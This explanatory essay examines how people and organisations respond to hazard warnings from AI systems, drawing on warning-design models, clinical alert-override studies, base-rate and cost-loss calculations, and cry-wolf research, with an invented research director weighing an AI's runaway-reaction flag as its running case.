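# Whether Decision-Makers Heed Hazard Warnings from AI Systems

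## What it means to heed a warning from an AI system

A hazard warning is a message that a specific harm is likely enough to deserve attention or action. Smoke detectors, cockpit lights and hospital monitors have issued such warnings for decades. AI systems now warn of hazards that used to take an expert to spot. Software marks suspected bleeding on head scans, and language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) read plans for dangerous work and list hazards that the planners left out. A person or an organisation still decides how to respond, and may dismiss a correct warning or follow a wrong one. Many studies examine these two errors, but most of them concern devices much simpler than present AI.

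Suppose a research director has commissioned a chemical process, and an AI system has done most of the design. Shortly before the first pilot run, the system reports that one step could become a runaway reaction, in which the heat given off speeds up the reaction and, past a certain temperature, the cooling cannot keep up. A redesign would take four months. The director wants the project to go ahead, has never had a warning like this, and cannot check the chemistry alone.

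The case is invented, but parts of it already exist. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) lists ways engineers use language models to design industrial control systems, such as tuning controllers and drafting their code. It also cites an assessment that ranks process control as the least mature use of these models in its field. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) had a language model supervise a hypothetical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. They identified four cases, all involving loss of the condenser (the unit that turns vapour back into liquid), in which no single corrective action could rescue the plant. A warning about faults like those is most useful before anyone starts the plant up.

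### From detection to action

Five things have to happen before the director's warning can prevent anything. The system has to detect the hazard. The message has to reach someone who still works at the plant. Someone has to notice it, read it and understand what it is about. Someone has to believe it enough to think that the danger may be real and may concern this plant. Someone with authority then has to act, by ordering a test, a change or a halt.

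Researchers on warnings list more steps. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which a warning passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, who then has to pay attention, understand it, form a belief, find the motivation and act accordingly. The process can stop at any of these stages, according to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*. Drawing on disaster research, *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) gives a similar order, in which people receive, attend to and comprehend a warning before they process it further. People can also return to an earlier step. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021), on emergency messages to mobile phones, includes confirming the alert among the things recipients do, and a doubtful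 director would likewise send a chemist back to the calculations.

Models of this sort mostly describe a single person who receives the warning and is free to act on it, such as a householder who can leave or a worker who can put on goggles. In an organisation, the person who believes the warning may be a process engineer with no power to stop the project, so a model needs a separate step for authority. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make the same point about human oversight of AI in general, saying that an overseer must be able both to recognise that action is necessary and to carry it out.

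If each of the five steps in this chain succeeds 90% of the time, given that the previous step succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Improving detection alone to 99% raises the total only to about 65%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an organisation can have a very good detector and still prevent fairly little harm.

### Warnings, silences and overrides

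Detection has four possible outcomes: a hit (a warning when the hazard is present), a miss (silence when it is present), a false alarm (a warning when it is absent) and a correct silence. Safe and dangerous cases often look alike to the detector, so a designer who lowers the warning threshold gets fewer misses but more false alarms. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment modelled on factory inspection, in which participants lost two points for passing a defective item and one for rejecting a good one. At a reactor, the harm from a miss would exceed the harm from a false alarm by far more than two to one.

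People respond to a warning system through compliance, which means acting when a warning comes, and reliance, which means treating the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. The distinction came from an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and Meyer later built a general analysis on it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Douer and Meyer describe a compliant operator as dropping the current task to turn to the alarm, and a reliant operator as working on other things and trusting the system to give a warning when needed. Compliance and reliance are partly independent, so the research director might scrutinise the flagged reaction with great care and never look at the eleven other steps in the process, which the AI did not flag.

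*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that audited software, which tended to check another tool's alarms but accept its assurances. The paper suggests this happens because an alarm gives the auditor something to look for, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. Because the subjects were AI models, the result illustrates reliance but doesn't measure it in people.

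An override is a recorded decision to proceed despite a warning. The decision may be right or wrong, and the override rate alone does not show how often it is right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records and judged whether each alert and the doctor's response to it were appropriate.

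| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert appropriate | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert inappropriate | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 355 of the alerts, or 92.9%. The reviewers thought 340 of those overrides were justified and 92.4% of all responses were appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts were correct (a positive predictive value, or share of true warnings, of about 7%), and the doctors responded wrongly to 15 of them. For safety, this result is more informative than either overall percentage, since both mostly reflect responses to incorrect alerts. The findings call for some caution because Park and colleagues deliberately chose twenty drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and the reviewers' agreement was moderate about the alerts and weaker about the responses.

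Even counting overrides is difficult. The hospital's log showed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but the totals imply that doctors had overridden at least 155 of those 182, typically by issuing the same prescription again within 48 hours. The alerts also required no response, so a doctor who read one and disagreed left the same record as a doctor who never saw it. Some "overrides" may therefore be alerts the doctor never noticed.

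Comparing override rates can mislead just as badly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts, with override rates from 46% to 96%. In one, by Wong and colleagues, doctors in intensive care overrode 93.0% of alerts about doses, and reviewers found 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In another, by Cho and colleagues, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about dosing for patients' kidney function, and only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. The doctors with the higher override rate therefore wrongly overrode only roughly 10% of all their alerts, while the others wrongly overrode roughly 55%. Few researchers collect the information needed to see this. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covered 22 systematic reviews of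 alerts to physicians and found that ten reported override rates but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

Heeding a warning means finding out what it is based on, judging how likely and how bad the harm would be, and letting that assessment affect the decision. This is close to what researchers on AI advice call appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. (Reliance here covers any use of the advice, so it is broader than trust in silence.) *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) accordingly counts it as a success when people keep to a correct decision against wrong advice. Such studies score a response by whether the advice was correct, but a director has to decide before anyone knows. A director who responds to a warning about a reaction by sending it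 for a heat-release test, finds a wide margin and goes ahead has heeded the warning, even though the project log will show an override.

Under this definition, anybody who ignored a warning can claim afterwards to have weighed it, but others can check that claim because weighing leaves evidence, such as a test, a changed design or a stated reason. The reasons need checking too. In the studies that Poly and colleagues gathered, doctors who overrode warnings most often wrote that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Past tolerance is evidence in favor of an override, but a plan to monitor the patient justifies one only if somebody does the monitoring.

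Laboratory experiments can measure how much weight people give a warning. Douer and Meyer's participants judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with a red or green light from an imperfect classifier to help them. Someone who uses the light well will reject an item on weaker evidence when the light is red than when it is green. The gap between the person's cutoffs for red and green shows how much weight they give the light, and a gap of zero means they ignore it. Among participants who were poor at the task themselves and had an accurate classifier, the average gap was 2.0, so they heeded the warnings but gave them only about half the ideal weight of 3.9.

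### Alarms, scores and written findings

How closely a recipient can assess a warning depends on what it contains. A threshold alarm goes off when a measurement, such as a reactor's temperature, crosses a set limit. According to Douer and Meyer, these yes-or-no alarms are the most widely used decision aids. Such an alarm gives no reasons to assess, so the recipient can only decide whether to check the reactor.

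A risk score is a number, such as the probability of bleeding that an AI tool assigns to a head scan in an example from Gaube and colleagues. It carries more information than an alarm, because 5% and 60% call for different responses. But someone must still choose the score at which to act, and the score alone does not show what it is based on. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people with experience of AI in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One of them, a legal expert, complained that a defence lawyer cannot cross-examine a score that predicts reoffending, as they could an expert witness who made such a prediction.

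A written finding from a language model names the hazard and gives reasons. *HARNESS* (2025) describes a system for US Department of Energy sites that reads a work plan and reports relevant past events and any hazards and controls missing from the plan. The director's warning is also a written finding, and practically has to be, because an alarm has no temperature to measure before the pilot run. Wogalter and colleagues hold that an effective warning contains a signal word, a description of the hazard, its consequences and instructions for avoiding it. A written finding can include all four, and the reader can ask the model follow-up questions, which some of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees saw as an advantage of chatbots.

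Written findings have drawbacks. Wogalter and colleagues point out that few people will take the time to read a lengthy description of a hazard. Unsound reasons can also persuade people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance on AI advice overall but did not help participants resist bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. A false written report can also lead to substantial action. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe how such a report led the US military to begin planning a response to nuclear weapons components supposedly aboard a Chinese ship. People can check the reasons in a written finding, but this advantage is lost if nobody does.

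### How far the evidence carries over

Hardly anyone has studied leaders who received a warning from an AI about their own project. Most of the evidence concerns warnings that come often, are easy to act on and are soon shown to be right or wrong. The Seoul emergency department, with about 35 doctors, generated 39,286 medication alerts in eleven months, or over a thousand per doctor, and changing a prescription takes moments. Douer and Meyer's 60 students made a hundred judgements with each of two classifiers, saw "correct" or "incorrect" after every one, and had a point or two at stake each time. The hazard was also very common, since 40% of the items they inspected were defective.

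The director's warning is different because it is rare. Repeated warnings let people learn how much to trust a source, but they can also make people pay less attention. Neither has happened to someone who gets one such warning in a career.

Acting on the warning also means a four-month delay, which costs money and may damage the director's standing. Studies in which responding to a warning takes little money or effort cannot measure how much resistance this creates. But people may also read a warning that threatens a large project far more carefully than one about a dose of paracetamol.

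The warning may also take a long time to be proved right, if it ever is. If the director cancels the step, the reaction never takes place and nobody learns whether it would have run away. If the director proceeds, a few quiet weeks are weak evidence of safety, because a hazard with a one-in-fifty chance per batch would leave ten batches undisturbed about 82% of the time. People may still take the quiet as a sign of safety. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors living under surveillance in China, found that some of them relaxed their precautions after a long period without visible harm, although they understood the threat no better than before. They had received no explicit warnings, so the study is relevant to how people behave while a hidden risk persists, but not to how they respond to a warning.

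A finding from a hospital or a laboratory is therefore of much use for understanding the director only if it would still hold when a warning comes once, acting on it is expensive, and nobody can soon find out whether it was right. Nurses grow weary of bedside alarms because the alarms are repeated, so that finding applies poorly to a single report, though it becomes relevant if the same AI has sent the director two hundred minor flags that year. Evacuation orders are a closer match because they are rare and expensive to obey, but people find out within days whether the storm justified them. Findings about who has the authority to act probably carry over best, since an engineer who cannot stop a project is in the same position whether warnings come daily or once.

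## How false alarms and rare hazards determine when a warning deserves action

Before deciding how to respond to the flagged reaction, the research director needs to know how likely the flag is to be correct, and how likely it would have to be to justify a given response. Both probabilities are often much lower than people expect. The calculation is the same whether a warning comes once in a career or every morning.

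### Misses against false alarms

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. In this theory, a detector collects evidence and gives a warning when the amount passes a cutoff. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In the paper's example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. Because the ranges overlap, no cutoff can avoid both misses and false alarms.

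Swets and colleagues suppose that a radiologist reading mammograms who acts whenever the probability of cancer is at least 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the cutoff to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50, although the radiologist's skill is the same. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff, so changing the cutoff only moves the detector to another point on the same curve.

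Reducing both misses and false alarms takes better evidence. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. With this help, they could catch 80% of cancers instead of 67% at the same false-alarm rate, or cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8% while catching as many cancers as before.

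People can learn little from a warning unless they know how much evidence was needed to trigger it. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians look for cracks in them. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, so a reported crack was strong evidence from some technicians and almost no evidence from others. Language models probably vary in a similar way, since an engineer can ask one for "any possible hazard" or only for "serious hazards".

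### How often a flag is true

Suppose one project in 1,000 is hazardous, and the AI flags 90% of hazardous projects and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 projects, it would flag 90 of the 100 hazardous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones.

| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are true, which is about 1.8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any detector. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then true flags make up b × h of all cases and false flags make up (1 − b) × f, so

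positive predictive value = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

In this example, the share of flags that are true is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.77%. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase that share only to 2.0%, because false flags would still far outnumber true ones. For half the flags to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that looks for intruders on a computer network. He assumed a million log records a day, twenty of them left by intruders. A detector that caught all twenty and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records would still be wrong in a third of its alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went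 off.

Overall accuracy does not show how useful a system's warnings are. The AI in the example is right about 95% of projects, but a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how meteorologists met the same problem in 1884. Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had made 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", and 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley's forecasts were still useful, because he had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came true.

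Because hazards are rare, a long run of unflagged projects that prove safe is also poor evidence that the AI can detect hazards. Of the 94,915 projects that the AI leaves unflagged, only ten are hazardous, or about one in 9,500. But a much worse detector, which missed half of all hazards, would still be right about more than 99.9% of the projects it left unflagged.

The base rate is the least certain number in the example, because nobody can look it up for a new project. If the director's project belongs to a class of chemical processes in which one in 50 is hazardous, the same AI flag has a 27% chance of being true. People often neglect the base rate. Swets and colleagues report that manufacturers used the same cutoffs for HIV tests for low-risk blood donors, with about 30 infections per 100,000 people, and for visitors to methadone clinics, with about 45,000 per 100,000. For a project with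 few precedents, an honest estimate of the chance that the flag is true may be a range as wide as 2% to 27%.

### What a second flag adds

A flag is 18 times as likely to come from a hazardous project as from a safe one (90% divided by 5%). This likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of a hazard. The odds are 1 to 999 before any flag and 18 to 999 after one, which is the 1.8% already found. If another system of the same quality also flags the project, the odds become 324 to 999, or about 24%. Counting projects gives the same probability, because the second system would flag 81 of the 90 hazardous projects already flagged and about 250 of the 4,995 safe ones. A third such flag would raise the probability to about 85%. If the second system instead clears the project, the probability falls to about 0.19%.

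All this assumes the systems make errors independently. Suppose the new system still catches 90% of the hazards but repeats half of the first one's false alarms. Its flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and two flags together give about a 3% probability of a hazard. Asking the same model again would probably add very little information, and different models may share many mistakes too.

Even good evidence from two sources can leave a rare hazard unlikely. Swets and colleagues cite a 1991 calculation about screening a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom had HIV. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the confirmatory test had only a 13% probability of infection. The two tests multiplied the odds by about 50, whereas the director's two flags multiplied them by 324.

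### When acting is worth the cost

A probability of 1.8% does not by itself mean that the director should ignore the flag. Meteorologists have studied such choices since at least the 1920s with a model in which a person can pay a cost C to avoid a possible loss L. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives a decision rule from the days when the probability of bad weather is q. Protecting on those days costs C each time, while not protecting costs q × L on average, so protection is worthwhile when q is greater than C/L. Developers of AI weather models now use this framework to measure how useful their forecasts are, as in *GenCast* (2023) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026). The probabilities must be calibrated, as *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states explicitly.

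Many precautions prevent only part of a loss. The general rule is to act when

p × L × r > C,

where p is the probability of the hazard and r is the share of the loss that the action averts.

Ordinary businesses have good reason to act on small probabilities. Richardson collects estimates of C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent, from several trades. They include 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An orchard owner at the bottom of that range should protect the crop even when the threat has only a 2% chance of occurring. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, says forecasters may be right to overpredict fog at airports, a rare event, because the consequences of missing it are so serious.

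Suppose a runaway reaction would cost $100 million, the four-month redesign would cost $4 million and avert 70% of that loss, and cancelling the project would cost $25 million and avert all of it. The table gives the average total cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, if the director can't do any more testing.

| Evidence | Probability of hazard | Proceed | Pause and redesign | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
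| No flag | 0.01% | 0.01 | 4.0 | 25 |
| One flag | 1.8% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 25 |
| Two independent flags | 24% | 24.5 | 11.3 | 25 |
| Three independent flags | 85% | 85.4 | 29.6 | 25 |

Proceeding is the cheapest option when the probability of a hazard is below about 5.7%, redesigning from there to 70%, and cancelling above 70%. The director should therefore not redesign or cancel because of a single flag.

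But the director can also check the flag with a heat-release test. Suppose the test costs $50,000, is as accurate as the AI, and errs independently of it. A bad result would raise the probability that the flag is correct to 24% and justify the redesign, while a good result would lower it to 0.19%. Testing first and redesigning only after a bad result averts an expected $1.1 million of loss. This approach costs about $310,000 on average, including the redesigns that follow false results. The test is clearly worth doing even though the flag is 98% likely to be false, and it would be worth doing at any price up to about $850,000.

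A larger potential loss can also justify the pause. If the reaction could cost $1 billion, the $4 million redesign would avert an expected loss of $12.4 million, so the director should order it after a single flag if there is no time for a test.

Doctors divide their decisions in a similar way. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains a scheme by Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor does nothing when disease is very unlikely, treats without testing when it is likely enough, and tests in between. Testing is pointless outside the middle range because no result would change the decision.

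A designer can use the same reasoning to set a detector's cutoff. Swets and colleagues give a 1954 formula that sets it at a likelihood ratio equal to the odds against the hazard, multiplied by the cost of acting needlessly and divided by the net gain from acting when the hazard is real. For the $4 million redesign, that is 999 × 4/66, or about 61. One flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, which is too low, but two flags together reach 324. The test needs far less evidence than the redesign, so no single cutoff suits both. This is a strong reason for an AI to report a probability along with its flag. Richardson found that a yes-or-no rain forecast had no value for users whose C/L was below 0.2 or above 0.6, whereas probabilities from the same forecasting centre helped a much wider range of users.

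People's intuitions often differ from such calculations. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis that no test has confirmed. Based on the harms of the disease and of the treatment, the calculated threshold for treating was about a 2–3% chance of tuberculosis, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. The doctors may have minded a death from needless treatment more than a death from untreated disease. They may also have been allowing for factors the calculations left out, such as the strain on a poor clinic. A director with the same instincts would not act on one flag, and perhaps not on two.

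The rule also minimises average cost over many decisions, but the director is making only one. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, considers operators who have too little capital to survive a run of losses and so do better to protect at lower probabilities than the rule requires. With forecasts of low cloud at Seattle, the extra caution raised the average expense only from 10.3% to 11.2% of the losses that protection could prevent. A company that one explosion would bankrupt has a similar reason to redesign at a probability somewhat below 5.7%.

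### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

Because the rule multiplies probability by loss, a large enough loss can justify action however small the probability. In the director's case, a possible loss above about $54 billion would make the $4 million redesign worth buying even for a project that the AI had not flagged. At $10 trillion, the redesign would be worth buying at a probability of one in a million. Critics can fairly object that anyone who can imagine a terrible enough accident could use this rule to stop any project.

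Abandoning the rule does not remove the difficulty. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, recommending that someone give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. It may be timid, permitting someone to pass up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

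Some philosophers treat probabilities below some level as zero, which is a form of timidity. This would let the director ignore one-in-a-billion stories, but small risks add up. If 10,000 plants each ignored an independent one-in-10,000 chance of an explosion, there would be a 63% chance of at least one explosion. Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that dismisses precautions against remote catastrophes without also dismissing seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors. Another proposal is to cap how much any loss can count, but then, near the cap, a far worse disaster counts for hardly any more.

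*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) recommends treating decision theory as a tool that people may stop using when it gives absurd results with huge values. This is reasonable, but the director still has to judge where the tool stops working.

Nobody can learn from a few thousand past projects whether an AI's "one in a million" should have been one in a billion, so a calculation that depends on the difference has little evidence behind it. An AI that predicted catastrophe for every project would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so its warnings would not change the odds. Stopping a project can also have unlikely but terrible consequences, for instance if the plant would have made a medicine needed in an epidemic, so anyone who counts a tiny chance of disaster against proceeding must also count it against stopping.

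None of these replies settles what to do about a one-in-a-billion chance of an immense loss. The director's flag is a much easier case because 1.8% is close to the probability at which some orchard owners should protect their fruit, and the test costs $50,000.

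## How repeated false alarms reduce response

The director should test a flag that is 98% likely to be false, because the test costs much less than the accident would. But a director who tests fifty such flags will spend $2.5 million and has a 41% chance of finding no hazard. The fifty-first flag is as likely to be true as the first, and testing it is just as worthwhile, but a director who has seen fifty false alarms might not order the test.

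The cry-wolf effect is the loss of response that follows false alarms. Some of this loss may be sensible. If the director was initially unsure whether 2% or 27% of flags were true, fifty false ones in a row would practically rule out 27%. A lower estimate does harm only when it falls below the true rate, or when the director stops taking precautions that even the lower estimate justifies.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

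In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Breznitz described a long series of experiments on how false alarms affect people's fear and what they do about a threat. Volunteers received three warnings, A, B and C, before an electric shock, and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began, although they could have waited until well into Warning C. The later warnings came too late to affect their decision, so if people stopped believing the first warning, later ones might not persuade them to act.

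Breznitz also distinguished "naive" dangers, such as storms, from "cynical" ones, such as attackers, who can set off false alarms on purpose so that the real attack comes as more of a surprise. This distinction matters for warnings about violent users or computer network break-ins, where an attacker may be trying to make people stop responding to the warnings.

Later experiments measured how much false alarms reduce response. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true, for example. The other 10% answered all or none.

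Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms are indistinguishable. Suppose 75% are true and each correct choice earns one point. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers three quarters of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If answering one alarm is worthwhile, answering the next identical alarm is too, so the small minority who answered all or none of the alarms had the better policy, provided they chose correctly between the two. A director who matched would test about one flag in 56 and leave about 98% of the real hazards untested, although every flag was worth testing.

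People may have a better reason to ration their responses when they are busy with something else, as these students were. Bliss used three levels of alarm urgency, with green, yellow and red lights and matching cockpit sounds. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on the same 138 students, reports that making the alarms more urgent improved response rates only modestly, and that the difficulty of the main task also had a modest effect.

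Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests that false alarms should make people slower to act on alarms, and misses should make them less willing to trust that all is well when no alarm sounds. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 scored 30-second trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key.

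One group had no help. The other groups had a synthetic voice that announced failures, and they knew in advance whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | none | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Seconds to respond on trials with a true alarm | 0.91 (no alarm given) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
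| Accuracy at telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than students who had no aid. They still responded to 93% of its true alarms, but more slowly, apparently because they went back to check the gauge before pressing the key. The checking did not work very well, since they also responded to 35% of the false alarms.

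The false alarms also reduced reliance, which one would not expect from Meyer's distinction. Before any alert, tracking error averaged 243 among students with this aid, compared with 98 among those with a perfect aid and 131 among those with no aid. Because the aid never missed a failure, these students could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick until an alarm sounded. Misses had a narrower effect, since students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge more but responded to its rare alarms as fast as any other group.

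Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses because they are more noticeable. A student sees at once that an alarm was false, but may not notice a miss until the trial ends. That can't be the whole explanation, because a similar imbalance appeared in an experiment that reported both kinds of error after every trial. The difference in visibility would be much greater at a chemical plant, where testing reveals a false alarm within weeks but a missed hazard can stay hidden for years. A director could therefore come to distrust an AI because of its false alarms, even though its misses are more harmful.

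Each group had only about eight students, the session lasted under an hour, and failures were far more common than in most real systems. Even the "bad" aid was right in 40 of its 72 alarms, or 56%, while the director's flags are right less than 2% of the time. The experiment shows how false alarms can slow people down, but it provides little evidence about what happens after years of warnings that are nearly all false.

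### Air traffic and tornadoes

The effect is less consistent outside the laboratory. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts and found that 47% were false. The facilities with the most false alerts did not have more ignored or late responses to true alerts, or more cases in which aircraft came too close. This suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to ignore the system. Some collisions had previously been blamed in part on a cry-wolf effect, according to the journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009).

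The likely reason is that controllers did not depend on the alerts. They watch the traffic themselves, and Wickens and colleagues found that controllers had often begun to respond before the alert went off. A controller who has already seen the conflict loses little by distrusting the software. The director, however, can't see the runaway reaction coming and has only the AI's report until someone runs a test. So the controllers' good record is reassuring mainly about people who can observe the hazard directly.

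It also comes from a system in which about half the alerts were true. Some systems produce a much higher share of false alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African system had produced over eleven months and judged 313 of them false. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en route centres were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. But it based these estimates partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored might have counted as a nuisance.

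Tornado warnings are closer to the director's case in one respect, since most people who hear a warning can't judge the danger for themselves. Findings on whether false alarms reduce response to these warnings are mixed. Simmons and Sutter, in *False alarms, tornado warnings and tornado casualties* (2009), compared places across the United States and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false, other things being equal. Lim, Liu and Egnoto later surveyed residents of the southeastern states and found that the actual share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking protective action. People's estimates of that share were also unrelated to the actual share.

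Casualty figures record the harm that matters, but they cannot show why someone failed to take shelter, and places with many false warnings may differ from others in ways the analysis left out. Survey respondents describe the decision itself, but they may remember or report themselves as more careful than they were. The two findings may both be true. Residents who don't know the local false-alarm rate could still be slower to move because a neighbour or local official shrugged off the last warning.

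The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note on the wider research, *False alarms and near misses* (2023), concludes that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting early action over time. False alarms probably do reduce response, though the tornado evidence alone doesn't establish it. If Simmons and Sutter are right, even a few false alarms a year can weaken the response to later warnings.

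### What doctors do with prescribing alerts

The largest record of people overriding warnings comes from software that checks prescriptions. Nanji and colleagues, in a study included in Poly and colleagues' review, counted 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders by doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 52.6%. Reviewers examined a sample of 600 overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about 39,000 alerts.

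Alert types differ greatly, which the average doesn't show. The last column is the share of alerts that doctors overrode multiplied by the share of those overrides that reviewers thought were wrong.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
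| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85.0% | 57% | 37% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Dose for kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, but nearly all of their kidney overrides were mistakes. A hospital that looked only at override rates might have switched off both kinds of alert, including the kidney alerts that doctors should have heeded.

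Other studies support the finding on allergies. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) analysed more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings and found that clinicians overrode 81% of them in hospital and 77% outside it. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely. These warnings were mostly false alarms, and the clinicians had good evidence of that. Overrides were less often appropriate for hospital medication alerts more generally. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that prescribers at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode about 73% of alerts, and that about 40% of those overrides were inappropriate.

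Drug-interaction alerts are the most studied. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The figures for inappropriate overrides varied even more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Poly and colleagues found a similarly wide range in an overlapping literature, where 0% to 95% of interaction-alert overrides were appropriate.

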